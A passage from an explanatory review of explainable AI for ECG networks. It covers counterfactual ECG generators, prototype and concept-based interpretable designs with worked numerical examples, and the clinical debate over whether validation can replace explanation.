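with α = 25 × (1 − |S(x) − q|). If the original probability is 0.04 and the desired one is 0.2, α is 21 and the heartbeat has to stay almost the same. If the desired probability is 1, α falls to 1 and larger changes are allowed. Running through q = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 gives a series of heartbeats in which the diagnosis gradually appears.

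When an average heartbeat was altered to match a higher requested probability of first-degree block, the PR interval in lead II grew longer. For left bundle branch block, the QRS complex widened and the T wave in V1 grew taller. These changes match textbook descriptions of the two conditions. On 37,519 test ECGs, the probabilities for eight clearly defined diagnoses generally followed the requested values.

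Medical professionals checked the altered heartbeats for realism and known signs, but Vessies and colleagues report no ratings and don't say how many professionals took part. The failures they report are more informative. For one patient, the method could not raise the probability of atrial fibrillation above 0.4. It shrank the P wave without removing it, probably because the wave was unusually large and the penalty limited the changes. With the simplest of the three networks, the method also failed to raise the probability of low QRS voltage. In a patient whose right bundle branch block the network had missed, the altered ECG had a higher S wave in V1, a sign the original lacked. A developer can learn from this why the network missed the block, whereas there would have been little for a heatmap to mark.

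Because the input was a single median beat, the series for atrial fibrillation could not include an irregular rhythm.

### Building the prediction from the latent code

FactorECG, from the same Utrecht group, uses the latent code for the prediction itself. *External validation of an explainable electrocardiogram-only deep learning algorithm* (van de Leur, Bivona and colleagues, 2026) describes an autoencoder, trained on more than a million median beats, that reduces each beat to 32 numbers, of which 21 proved significant. A logistic regression then combines these 21 factors into a risk. To show what a factor means, the program varies it from −3 to 3, holds the others constant, and draws the decoded heartbeat at each step.

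The main application is cardiac resynchronisation therapy, in which a pacemaker stimulates both ventricles of a weak heart so that they contract together. Many patients do not benefit, and doctors choose candidates partly by looking for left bundle branch block. Wouters and colleagues applied FactorECG to 1,306 Dutch patients. According to *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony*, it predicted death, a heart transplant or an implanted heart pump with a C-statistic (interpreted like an AUROC) of 0.69, compared with 0.57 for European guideline criteria and 0.61 for the area under the QRS complex.

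van de Leur and colleagues then tested the model on 161 patients in Virginia, of whom 71 did not respond, meaning that the volume of the contracted left ventricle had not shrunk by at least 15% after six months. The C-statistic was 0.67, against 0.51 for American criteria for left bundle branch block. This comparison was easy to win. Since 87% of these patients met the criteria, only about 21 did not. Even if all 21 had been non-responders, the criteria would have reached only (1 + 21/71)/2 = 0.65.

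The prediction depended most on factor 9. As this factor varies, the heartbeat changes from a left to a right bundle branch block pattern and the S waves in the right chest leads become smaller. Cardiologists would expect this factor to matter, because the pacemaker corrects delayed activation of the left ventricle. But factor 9 is hard to name precisely, because it changes several parts of the heartbeat at once.

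The regression receives only the 21 factors, so the drawings cannot leave out anything it used. With qLST, however, the network being explained may use details that the autoencoder never learned to draw.

### Adversarial generators and diffusion models

In *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework* (2024), Jang, Jo and colleagues describe GCX, a method that makes two altered versions of each ECG, one that raises the output of the network being explained and one that lowers it. GCX, which they published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce ECGs that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. They applied GCX to eight networks trained on PTB-XL, a German collection, and MIMIC-IV, an American hospital collection.

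Six of the networks each measured one known feature in lead II: the height of the P, R or T wave, the PR interval, the time between beats, or the variability of that time. In each case, that feature changed in the expected direction. For instance, the PR interval lengthened when the PR network's output rose. This is a useful minimum test, but a generator can hardly change the output of an accurate PR network without changing the PR interval.

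The other two networks estimated potassium levels and detected atrial fibrillation:

| Output | Changes as the output rose | Changes as the output fell |
|---|---|---|
| Potassium level | Taller T wave, longer PR interval, wider QRS complex | Lower T wave, taller P wave, ST depression, prominent U wave (a small wave after the T wave) |
| Probability of atrial fibrillation | P wave disappears, rhythm becomes irregular | Distinct P waves, regular rhythm |

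The potassium heatmap highlighted the T wave but could not show that the wave had grown taller. The atrial fibrillation heatmap highlighted the P wave but did not capture the irregular rhythm. GCX works on whole recordings, so it could show the rhythm change that qLST could not.

Jang and colleagues checked the changes with paired t-tests, and all were significant. These tests show that a feature moved in the expected direction on average, but not that it did so in every patient. Agreement with textbooks also makes the altered ECGs plausible, but it doesn't show that each change affected the network. All the researchers founded or worked for Medical AI, a South Korean company, and they measured the features with a proprietary program that others cannot inspect. *CoFE* (Jang, Song and Jo, 2025), from the same company, presents a follow-up tool with the same two clinical examples.

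Diffusion models learn to remove noise from a signal in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, a program can add some noise to the patient's ECG and then remove it, steering each step towards the desired prediction. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes this kind of model for photographs of the retina. Arends and colleagues say that diffusion models and autoencoders have begun to produce recognisable changes in ECGs, such as a different T-wave shape.

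An altered ECG can also be made without a generator. In *Interpretable ECG analysis for myocardial infarction detection through counterfactuals* (2025), Tanyel, Atmaca and colleagues wanted to show clinicians how an ECG of a heart attack differs from a healthy one. According to their 2023 preprint, they extracted features from each heartbeat, trained a model made of decision trees, searched for feature values that would change the model's prediction, and drew those values back onto the ECG. This avoids invisible noise, but it explains the decision-tree model, not a network that takes the raw recording as input.

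### Changes the network may have ignored

A generator alters an ECG by producing another that fits its model of realistic ECGs. Realistic ECGs differ in many ways at once, so some of the changes may have no effect on the prediction.

In *ExECG* (2026), altering an ECG raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation from 0.0005 to 0.7712. The alteration included relevant signs, but it also made the shape of the waves vary from beat to beat, which *ExECG* describes as not directly attributable to atrial fibrillation. Jang and colleagues saw something similar, but they describe QRS complexes that vary in shape as part of the typical "irregularly irregular" pattern. However, that term refers to the timing of the beats, and atrial fibrillation usually doesn't change the shape of the QRS complex. The variation could be a side effect of the generator, or the networks may have used it to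 make their predictions.

A developer could find out which changes were necessary for the prediction by undoing them one at a time. The changes to the QRS shapes were necessary only if restoring the original shapes makes the probability fall far below 0.77. The usual quality measures do not test this. Mozolewski and colleagues score their altered ECGs on validity (whether the prediction changes), sparsity (how little of the ECG changes) and stability, among other things. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, report that 94.68% of their altered chest X-rays changed the classifier's prediction, but invisible noise could score just as well on validity.

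### Details the generator cannot draw

The opposite error is harder to notice, because nothing appears on the tracing. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models*, measured how much useful information an autoencoder loses. They trained theirs on about 3.4 million ECGs from Boston and Brazil. It rebuilt median beats with a typical error of 0.006 millivolts per sample, or 0.06 millimetres on paper, and a correlation with the originals that rounded to 1.00. They then trained models to predict age, sex and death within five years:

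| Model and input | Age: average error | Sex: AUROC | Death: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, original median beats | 7.60 years | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Deep network, rebuilt median beats | 8.33 years | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Linear model, 80 latent factors | 10.04 years | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Even a nearly perfect copy of an ECG lacked something that the first network had used. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest that the copy lost rare or faint details, such as pacing spikes and low-voltage, high-frequency signals that often come from muscle. Some of these details could be shortcuts. For example, a network might learn to recognise an ECG cart by a faint mark that its filter leaves on the signal. If the autoencoder smoothed that mark away, the altered ECG could not show it, and the doctor would see only the sensible changes that were left.

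Developers can check for part of this problem by running the network on the autoencoder's copy of the ECG before altering it. If the patient's original ECG scores 0.95 and the unaltered copy scores 0.60, the autoencoder has lost much of the evidence. The qLST training would not count that loss as a change, because it compares the altered heartbeat with the copy, not the original.

FactorECG also applies a simple regression to latent factors. Its explanation fits the model closely, but Patlatzoglou and colleagues' results (last row of the table) suggest that such a model may predict less accurately. In their study, a more flexible model did better than the linear one using the same 80 factors (8.38 years, 0.91 and 0.81), so the linear model lost accuracy partly because the factors did not separate the relevant features cleanly.

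Jang and colleagues acknowledge that altered ECGs may contradict medical knowledge if the network performs poorly or relies on artefacts, and they recommend GCX mainly for well-trained networks. But a developer looking for shortcuts the network has learned would want to see those contradictions.

### More than one nearest ECG

In the imaginary network that multiplies two signs, a patient with 1 mm of ST elevation and 1 mm of reciprocal depression has two equally near counterfactuals, because removing either sign brings the score to zero. If the program shows only the counterfactual that removes the elevation, the doctor may conclude that the depression did not matter. Showing both would be more accurate but would give the doctor more tracings to compare.

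In many of these cases, the altered ECG depends on how the program measures distance from the original. For the first-degree block, a program that measures distance in milliseconds would shorten the PR interval, while one that uses voltages might erase the P wave. Using a generator may not prevent this, because its training data probably include patients with atrial fibrillation, whose ECGs have no P waves.

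Clinicians have so far judged altered ECGs mostly by appearance, and their opinions are divided. All five people in Beck and John's survey preferred a heatmap. None of the generator studies described here measured whether doctors made better diagnoses or caught more of a network's errors with altered ECGs. Altered ECGs could carry a greater risk of overreliance than heatmaps, because one that looks like a textbook example makes a wrong prediction more convincing.

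### From a change in the score to a sign of disease

Shortening the PR interval on a tracing lowers the network's score but does not change the patient's heart. A counterfactual ECG can therefore show what causes the network's output, but not what causes the disease. To find a new sign of disease, researchers have to measure the proposed sign in real patients rather than in generated ECGs.

In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 262,554 Swedish ECGs linked to death certificates to predict sudden cardiac death within a year. It reached an AUROC of 0.872 in patients under 80 who were excluded from training. To see what the network had detected, they encoded 56 heartbeats with an autoencoder and moved each code in the direction that raised the predicted risk. They repeated this until the heartbeat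 reached the 90th percentile of risk, up to a limit of 2,000 times.

Several of the resulting changes were already known signs of heart disease, such as a leftward shift in the heart's electrical axis. In lead aVL, a slurred end to the R wave replaced a sharp S wave, a change that was new to the researchers. A heatmap of the same ECG also highlighted this region but did not show what had changed there.

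The researchers then measured the slurring by how much the voltage changes from one sample to the next between the R peak and the end of the QRS complex. Less change was associated with a higher risk of sudden death in Sweden and of dangerous ventricular rhythms in the United States. Both associations held after the researchers accounted for heart rate, intervals and electrical axis. In a smaller Taiwanese group, the association was similar in size but not significant. The evidence for slurring as a marker of risk is much stronger than the evidence for the R-wave downslope as a marker of sex, because slurring predicted outcomes in real ECGs from different countries and equipment.

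The altered heartbeats may not show everything that influenced the published predictions. The main network used ten-second recordings, but a version retrained on single beats guided the generator. Networks trained on any one lead also had AUROCs almost as high as the twelve-lead network's, so aVL may just be the lead where the slurring is easiest to see.

Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that scattered scar tissue in the heart muscle could break up the electrical wave as it spreads, causing both the slurring and the deaths. In the few patients with heart MRI scans, reviewers who did not know the predicted risk found faint, widespread signs of possible scarring more often among those in the top tenth of predicted risk. The researchers call these findings speculative and propose comparing ECGs with biopsies of heart muscle.

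## Can an ECG network be built so that its reasoning is readable?

Heatmaps and altered ECGs explain a network after someone has trained it. Other researchers change the network itself, so that every prediction depends on something a doctor can inspect, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has urged for high-stakes decisions. ECG researchers have tried four main designs:

| Design | How it reaches a diagnosis | What the doctor gets |
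|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | Compares the new ECG with stored pieces of real ECGs | The new ECG beside the best-matching stored example |
| Split network | Runs separate networks for the shape of a beat and for the rhythm | Two predictions, usually with a heatmap for each |
| Concept-based network | Predicts named findings, then calculates the diagnosis from them | A list such as "no P waves: 90%, irregular beats: 90%" |
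| Feature-based model | Measures intervals and wave heights, then applies a formula or decision trees | The measurements and how far each one raised or lowered the risk |

### From similarity to a diagnosis

An early prototype network for ECGs, by Ming, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes*, sorted single heartbeats into five groups. Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoECGNet*, extended the idea to twelve leads and all 71 labels in the PTB-XL collection. Two physicians first grouped the labels by how doctors recognise them. They assigned 16 to rhythm, 52 to the shape of the waves and 3 to patterns across the whole ECG, such as electrolyte disturbances. Each group has its own network, or branch. The branch for wave shapes works as follows:

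1. A convolutional network converts the ten-second recording into 32 time steps, each described by 512 numbers.
2. Each prototype covers three time steps, or about 0.94 seconds. The program slides it along the recording and calculates its similarity to the ECG at every position.
3. The average of the five highest similarities becomes that prototype's score.
4. A final layer multiplies every prototype's score by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability for each diagnosis.

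The similarity between a piece of the new ECG, z, and a prototype, p, is

S(z, p) = a × (z · p) / (|z| |p|),

where z and p are lists of numbers, z · p is the sum of their products, |z| and |p| are their lengths, and a is a scaling factor. During training, a prototype is only a list of numbers. The program then replaces it with the most similar piece of a training ECG that has the right diagnosis, so every finished prototype comes from a real patient.

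Suppose that z is (3, 4) and a prototype for a heart attack is (4, 3). The products add up to 24 and both lengths are 5, so the fraction is 24/25 = 0.96. If a is 5, the score is 4.8. Suppose also that a second heart attack prototype scores 1.2, one for left bundle branch block scores 4.0 and one for a normal ECG scores 2.0. Before training adjusts them, the weights are 1 for a diagnosis's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The total for a heart attack is

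4.8 + 1.2 − 0.5 × 4.0 − 0.5 × 2.0 = 3.0,

which gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻³) = 95%. If the best match had scored 0 instead of 4.8, the total would be −1.8 and the probability 14%.

### What the best match leaves out

A doctor who saw only the best match in this example would not learn that a bundle branch block prototype had scored almost as high. The real network has 1,037 prototypes: 5 for each rhythm label, 18 for each wave-shape label and 7 for each of the other three labels. Sethi and colleagues penalise weights that connect a diagnosis to other diagnoses' prototypes, so many prototypes may matter little to a given diagnosis, but a single match can still be a small part of the calculation.

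*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for structural heart disease with 14 prototypes for each of 12 diagnoses. When an ECG's similarity to a prototype rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a diagnosis rose only about 3% more if the prototype belonged to that diagnosis than if it belonged to another. Song, Sethi and colleagues attribute this small difference to a strong penalty on all weights and to heart diseases that often occur together.

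The similarity score also does not show what the two ECGs have in common. In one of Sethi and colleagues' examples, the network matched a patient's ECG to a stored heart attack with a score of 9.09. They think the match was due to ST elevation in leads such as V2 to V4, but they inferred this by looking at the two tracings. Readers of a heatmap must similarly guess why a wave is red. For rhythm diagnoses, the display highlights lead II to help the viewer, even though the network compares all twelve leads.

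Even the highlighted window in the wave-shape branch may be misleading. Song and colleagues point out that each time step depends on a much longer stretch of ECG than the display highlights. With the usual layer sizes for this type of network, three neighbouring steps can depend on 499 samples. At 100 samples per second, that is about five seconds, or half the recording, although the samples near the centre probably have the most influence.

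Song and colleagues avoid this problem by cutting the recording into 19 overlapping one-second windows and running the network on each separately, so nothing outside the highlighted window can affect the match. But a one-second window cannot show a rhythm that develops over several beats.

### Does the match look right to a doctor?

Sethi and colleagues asked a cardiologist and an internist to rate every prototype from 1 to 5 on how clear it was and how well it represented its diagnosis. The cardiologist's average score for representing the diagnosis was 4.29, and the internist's was 3.59. Both gave higher scores for clarity. The averages exclude prototypes that the physicians thought were mislabeled, which would have been the most misleading. The physicians also saw no new ECGs, so their ratings cannot show whether they would find an ECG similar to the prototypes the network matched it with.

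Song and colleagues tested this with seven final-year medical students and 20 ECGs, comparing two prototype networks. One learned its prototypes from the diagnoses in PTB-XL. The other, ProtoSSL, learned 1,000 prototypes from a large collection of ECGs without using diagnoses, by treating recordings from the same patient as similar. A program then assigned 14 of these prototypes to each PTB-XL label and matched them to real examples.

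| | Learned with diagnoses | ProtoSSL |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 66% | 91% |
| Prototype and new ECG are a convincing match | 68% | 83% |
| AUROC on PTB-XL | 0.900 | 0.881 |

The network with the higher AUROC gave the less convincing explanations. The students rejected nearly a third of its matches and a sixth of ProtoSSL's, although all 20 predictions were correct for both networks. Cardiologists might have recognised some similarities the students missed, but the result shows that two ECGs can be close together in a network's feature space without looking alike to a trained reader.

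Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether prototypes are meaningful. In another experiment, Song and colleagues built prototypes on the pretrained network ECGFounder. They got an AUROC of 0.785 when they found the prototypes by clustering similar pieces of ECG, and 0.788 when they started from random lists of numbers and replaced each with the nearest real example.

Neither group tested whether prototypes help doctors catch errors. When the network is wrong, it would still show a real example of the disease it predicted, such as an ECG from a heart attack with ST elevation like the patient's. In the skin cancer experiment with lay people, similar images helped slightly when the AI was right and did about as much harm when it was wrong.

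Prototypes may be more useful to developers, who can look up where each one came from. If most of the 18 prototypes for left ventricular hypertrophy came from one recording device, for example, developers would have reason to suspect that the network had learned a shortcut.

### Separating shape from rhythm

A heatmap often cannot show whether a network recognised atrial fibrillation from the waves or from the rhythm. In *xECGArch*, Goettling, Hammer and colleagues (2024) therefore trained two networks to detect it from a single lead. The short-term network's filters can combine evidence from at most 0.6 seconds, enough for one beat at heart rates up to 100 beats per minute. The long-term network can use the whole ten-second recording. The final prediction is a weighted average of their outputs, with weights of 1 and about 1.27.

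The two outputs could be informative even without a heatmap. If only the long-term network detected atrial fibrillation, the doctor would have reason to check the spacing of the beats first. But the long-term network's output may not depend on rhythm alone, because the network can also use the shape of the waves. The short-term network cannot compare distant beats, but it averages its features over the whole recording, so it could estimate the heart rate from how often a QRS complex appears.

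On 986 test ECGs, the short-term network was right 94.0% of the time, the long-term network 95.0% and the two combined 95.3%. Goettling and colleagues conclude from the improvement that the networks use different information. However, the combination classified only about three more ECGs correctly than the long-term network alone, and averaging two similar networks can also produce a small gain.

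To show which waves mattered, xECGArch still needs heatmaps. Goettling and colleagues compared 13 attribution methods with a perturbation test that measured how quickly the network's error grew. They ran the test twice, once replacing points with values on a straight line between their neighbours and once setting them to zero. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Short-term, straight line | Long-term, straight line | Short-term, zero | Long-term, zero |
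|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition (related to LRP) | 0.546 | 0.817 | 0.209 | 0.306 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 0.248 | 0.852 | 0.261 | 0.350 |
| Grad-CAM variant | 0.427 | 0.601 | 0.232 | 0.297 |
| Gradient times input | 0.270 | 0.240 | 0.529 | 0.712 |
| Random order | 0.129 | 0.087 | 0.252 | 0.303 |

Deep Taylor decomposition did very well in the test with straight lines but no better than random order in the test with zeros. Gradient times input had an advantage in the test with zeros because it estimates how far the score would fall if a voltage became zero. Goettling and colleagues chose deep Taylor decomposition and report that it was 24% better than the next method. That figure matches the average of the two straight-line columns, which leaves out the results with zeros.

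The choice of explanation method changes what a doctor would see. For the long-term network, deep Taylor decomposition highlighted the QRS complexes, which fits a network that measures rhythm. Gradient times input mainly highlighted the stretch before each complex, where a cardiologist would look for P waves. Goettling and colleagues define an explanation as trustworthy when it matches clinical knowledge, but an explanation that is plausible in this sense may not be faithful to how the network reached its result.

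*Cardiologist-level interpretable knowledge-fused deep neural network for automatic arrhythmia diagnosis* describes another network with separate short-term and long-term parts. An attention layer indicates which parts of the input mattered, so this network also relies on a kind of importance map. A final module uses medical knowledge to correct some of the network's rhythm diagnoses.

### Named findings and what can leak through them

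A concept-based network gives the doctor statements to check. Goettling and colleagues describe a 2021 network by Jo and colleagues that comes close to this design. Separate modules detect features such as whether P waves are present and whether the beats are irregular, and Grad-CAM shows which parts of the ECG each module used. Across several collections of ECGs, the network's average sensitivity for atrial fibrillation was 99.0% and its average specificity was 98.9%.

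Doctors can also correct such a network. Imagine one that calculates

log-odds of atrial fibrillation = −6 + 5 × (no P waves) + 5 × (irregular beats),

where each finding is a probability between 0 and 1. If both are 0.9, the log-odds are 3 and the probability of atrial fibrillation is 95%. A doctor who can see clear P waves changes the first finding to 0, and the probability falls to 18%. Heatmaps offer no such control.

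The findings may carry more information than their names suggest, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose developers train both stages together and atrial fibrillation is more common on cart A than on cart B. The network could learn to output 0.95 for "no P waves" for patients from cart A and 0.85 for similar patients from cart B. A doctor would read both as "no P waves", but the difference of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the log-odds of atrial fibrillation, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6. A network with dozens of findings could carry much more hidden information this way.

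Developers can reduce leakage by training the first stage only on findings that doctors have labelled, or by passing on only a yes or no for each finding. The second method also discards real uncertainty, such as doubt about a very small P wave. To check for leakage, developers can try to use the findings to predict which ECG cart made the recording, or replace the network's findings with a cardiologist's and measure how much the diagnoses change.

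A more basic limit is that someone has to name the findings in advance, as *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* notes. This is possible for atrial fibrillation, but nobody has a full list of the ECG signs of a weak left ventricle. Written descriptions are more flexible than a fixed list. *Clinically Interpretable Zero-Shot ECG Classification via Multimodal Learning and Expert-Aligned Descriptors*, by de Souza, Fernandes and colleagues, uses descriptions that reflect expert knowledge to classify ECGs, including diagnoses without labelled training examples. These descriptions still depend on what experts already know.

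### Models built on measurements

A model can start from measurements like those in older ECG software instead of learning to recognise findings. Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues took this approach in *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2023) to find blocked coronary arteries in patients without the classic ST elevation. They developed the model on 4,026 patients with chest pain and tested it on 3,287 from other sites.

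The researchers selected 73 of 554 measurements and compared ten types of model. The best was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. At the outside sites, it reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for practising clinicians and 0.75 for a commercial ECG program.

The measurements used by the random forest are readable, but nobody can follow a prediction through so many trees, so Al-Zaiti and colleagues used SHAP values to explain its predictions. SHAP values are also attributions, but they apply to named measurements. Some of the most important measurements, such as slight ST depression in V1 and V2, are easy to check on the tracing, but others, such as a summary of the angle between the directions of the QRS complex and the T wave, are not.

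An additive model needs no separate explanation. It calculates

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where each x is a measurement and each f is a curve that the developer can draw. One curve might show, for instance, how the risk rises as the QRS complex widens. The curves and the constant b are the whole model, so the explanation is faithful. But the model cannot represent a rule that requires two signs together, such as ST elevation multiplied by reciprocal depression, unless the developer adds a term for that pair.

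All these models depend on accurate measurements. The random forest missed 28 patients with blocked arteries at the outside sites, and 13 of them had noisy or drifting recordings. Noise can distort a measurement before the model receives it, but a doctor may notice the mistake by comparing the reported value with the tracing.

### The cost in accuracy

Making a model readable probably reduces its accuracy most when the model can use only measurements that people have thought of. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz consider such models easier to interpret but limited by the quality and completeness of their features. For example, Hicks and colleagues' simple model of QRS measurements was much worse than their deep network at identifying patients' sex.

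Prototype networks learn their own features and lose much less performance. On PTB-XL, Sethi and colleagues report an AUROC, averaged across the labels, of 0.913 for ProtoECGNet and 0.925 for the best ordinary network they trained. When they weighted common diagnoses more heavily, the scores were 0.907 and 0.908. The loss was largest for rhythm, where the prototype branch reached 0.906 and an ordinary network reached 0.940. For wave shapes, the prototype branch did better (0.905 against 0.887).

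Song and colleagues provide a broader test on six collections of ECGs. They compared prototype networks with ordinary networks built on the same type of encoder, the part that converts an ECG into features. In one comparison they trained both from scratch. In the other, both used encoders pretrained on the same unlabelled ECGs and then left unchanged. The AUROCs were:

| Collection | Prototypes, from scratch | Ordinary, from scratch | Prototypes, pretrained | Ordinary, pretrained |
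|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext (structural heart disease) | 0.805 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.824 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (diagnoses and outcomes) | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.806 | 0.805 |
| ZZU pECG (children's heart disease) | 0.790 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.810 |
| PTB-XL (ECG diagnoses) | 0.900 | 0.922 | 0.881 | 0.878 |
| Georgia (ECG diagnoses) | 0.862 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| CODE-15% (ECG diagnoses and death) | 0.962 | 0.964 | 0.949 | 0.964 |

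When trained from scratch, the two designs have the same average AUROC, 0.854. With pretraining, the prototype network's average is about 0.011 lower than the other design's, mostly because of the children's ECGs. It would therefore wrongly rank about 11 more of every 1,000 pairs of patients in which one has a condition and the other doesn't.

The gap can be wider when the comparison is with the best ordinary network available. ECGFounder scored 0.930 on PTB-XL and 0.915 on the Georgia collection. ProtoSSL scored 0.911 and 0.883, even though Song and colleagues had trained it further on each collection and had not done so with ECGFounder. ECGFounder had an advantage on these tasks because it had already been trained on millions of ECGs with similar labels. On EchoNext, MIMIC-IV-ECG and CODE-15%, the further-trained ProtoSSL came within 0.005 of the best ordinary network or beat it.

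Adding prototypes can recover some of the lost accuracy, but it makes the model harder to read. When Song and colleagues gave each diagnosis 83 prototypes instead of 14, the pretrained prototype network matched its ordinary counterpart on EchoNext, with both scoring 0.824. A doctor would then have to consider 996 stored examples to follow the whole calculation.

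## Does a trustworthy ECG network need an explanation at all?

Doctors often use treatments that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. *The Artificial Intelligence Act approved by the EU* (Szymański, Rademakers and Fraser, 2024) suggests that cardiologists could judge AI the same way, without necessarily demanding explanations. Others want networks whose workings people can understand, or explanations that allow someone to take responsibility for a decision. Whether an explanation is needed may depend on the task, because a doctor can check some ECG predictions against the tracing and others only with a further test.

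### Validation in place of explanation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) is the best-known case against relying on explanations. It argues that current methods are unlikely to create justified trust, transparency or protection from bias for decisions about individual patients. It recommends relying instead on thorough validation, both on the developer's own data and at other hospitals. Ghassemi still sees a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring AI systems, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*.

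In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues (2021) caution against requiring explanations of black-box systems, because the black box still makes the decision and the explanation gives users a false impression that they understand it better. They call this "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. The objection applies well to LIME, which fits a second, simpler formula to the network's output. A plain gradient comes from the network itself and can describe exactly how sensitive the output is to small changes in the ECG, but a doctor who reads it as a reason for the diagnosis will also misunderstand the network.

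Validation can show that a network is right for 95% of patients, but not which patients it will get wrong. Tests at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut that works at all of them. The comparison with medicines is weaker here too, because a network's input changes with the recording machine, while a tablet has the same ingredients everywhere. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, partly because they think clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of AI.

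A faithful explanation of each prediction would therefore be valuable, but ECG heatmaps have not proved reliably faithful. Ghassemi and colleagues object to current methods, so a better method could meet their objections. In practice, developers often skip the validation that is supposed to replace explanations. Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* that fewer than 15% of published AI models for children's rhythm disorders were validated on independent data from several centres.

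### Readable from the start

*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (Rudin, 2019) responds to the same weakness differently, by recommending that high-stakes decisions rest on models people can read. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot know where. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate.

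ECG research supports the point about accuracy better than the point about readability. Song and colleagues' prototype networks lost little or no accuracy on average, but a doctor can follow only their last step, which adds up similarities computed from features nobody can read. Additive models are readable throughout, but they can use only signs that someone has thought to measure.

A hospital might still prefer a less accurate model if doctors acted on its results more often. Suppose that 30 people in a screening programme have a weak left ventricle. A black box detects 27 of them, and doctors order a scan for half of those, which finds 13 or 14 cases. A readable model detects only 25, but doctors order a scan for 60% of them, which finds 15. The readable model comes out ahead only because doctors follow up an extra 10 percentage points of its detections, and nobody has shown that readable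 ECG networks produce such an increase.

### Oversight, consent and accountability

Explanations could also serve people other than the doctor who reads the ECG. In *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2021) conclude that explainability can contribute to trustworthy AI, but that its benefits still need to be proven in practice. They recommend other measures too, such as external validation, regulation and reports on data quality.

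The strongest argument for explanations is that a doctor who is responsible for a decision needs some basis for overruling the network. Szymański and colleagues object that a black box leaves doctors legally responsible for results they cannot verify. However, they propose clinical evidence as the remedy, and think doctors should refuse to "push the button" unless suitable clinical studies have shown that the tool produces the desired outcome in the intended patients.

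Patients need less technical detail to give consent, and a heatmap of the QRS complex doesn't show what they need to know. A patient deciding whether to have an ultrasound scan needs to know that a network suggested it, how often such suggestions are right, and what happens if they decline.

Accountability matters most after something has gone wrong. An investigator would need the original recording, the version of the network, its output, and what the doctor saw and did. A faithful explanation could help show why the network failed, but an unfaithful one could lead the investigator to blame muscle noise for an error that came from a shortcut, and the hospital would then fix the wrong problem.

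### Atrial fibrillation and a weak left ventricle

For atrial fibrillation, the doctor can check the tracing, which is better evidence than a heatmap regardless of which features the network used. A readable network that reported "no P waves" and "irregular beats" would make the check quicker, so Rudin's proposal suits this task. But the Swedish primary care study showed that doctors do not always check, so a hospital could require a doctor to confirm the rhythm on the tracing before prescribing an anticoagulant.

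Heatmaps may be more useful as pointers in long recordings. A 24-hour recording contains 2,880 strips of 30 seconds, and atrial fibrillation may appear in only one of them. If a heatmap highlights that strip, the doctor can go straight to it and judge the rhythm without trusting the map. The map would not help if the network had missed the episode.

The situation is different when a network predicts *future* atrial fibrillation from an ECG with a normal rhythm. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz describe standard ECG reading as having modest sensitivity for this. A doctor would see normal P waves and regular beats, which would not contradict the prediction.

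A weak left ventricle presents the same difficulty, but an ultrasound scan can show whether the ventricle is weak now, so the doctor only has to decide whether to order one. In the earlier example of screening 1,000 people, 27 of the 124 whom the network flagged had a weak ventricle (22%), compared with 3 of the other 876 (0.3%). If a hospital considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a needless scan, it should scan anyone whose chance of having a weak ventricle is above 1/(1 + 19) = 5%. That includes everyone the network flags, unless something distinguishes the 27 from the 97 false alarms. A heatmap is unlikely to do so, because the doctor does not know what a weak ventricle looks like on an ECG.

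A large trial shows that a network's result can improve care. In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned primary care teams to receive a network's results or to provide usual care. Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients whose teams received the results and 1.6% of patients under usual care. The trial did not test an explanation of the results.

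Even so, only about half of the patients with a positive result had an ultrasound scan, compared with 38% of similar patients in usual care. Some doctors may have had good reasons not to order one. An explanation might have persuaded others to order the scan, but it could have persuaded them as easily for false alarms as for real cases. A false alarm would then have led to an unnecessary scan, which is much less harmful than unnecessary treatment.

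### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI. Szymański and colleagues explain that this category includes AI medical devices in risk class IIa or above, which an outside body must assess before sale.

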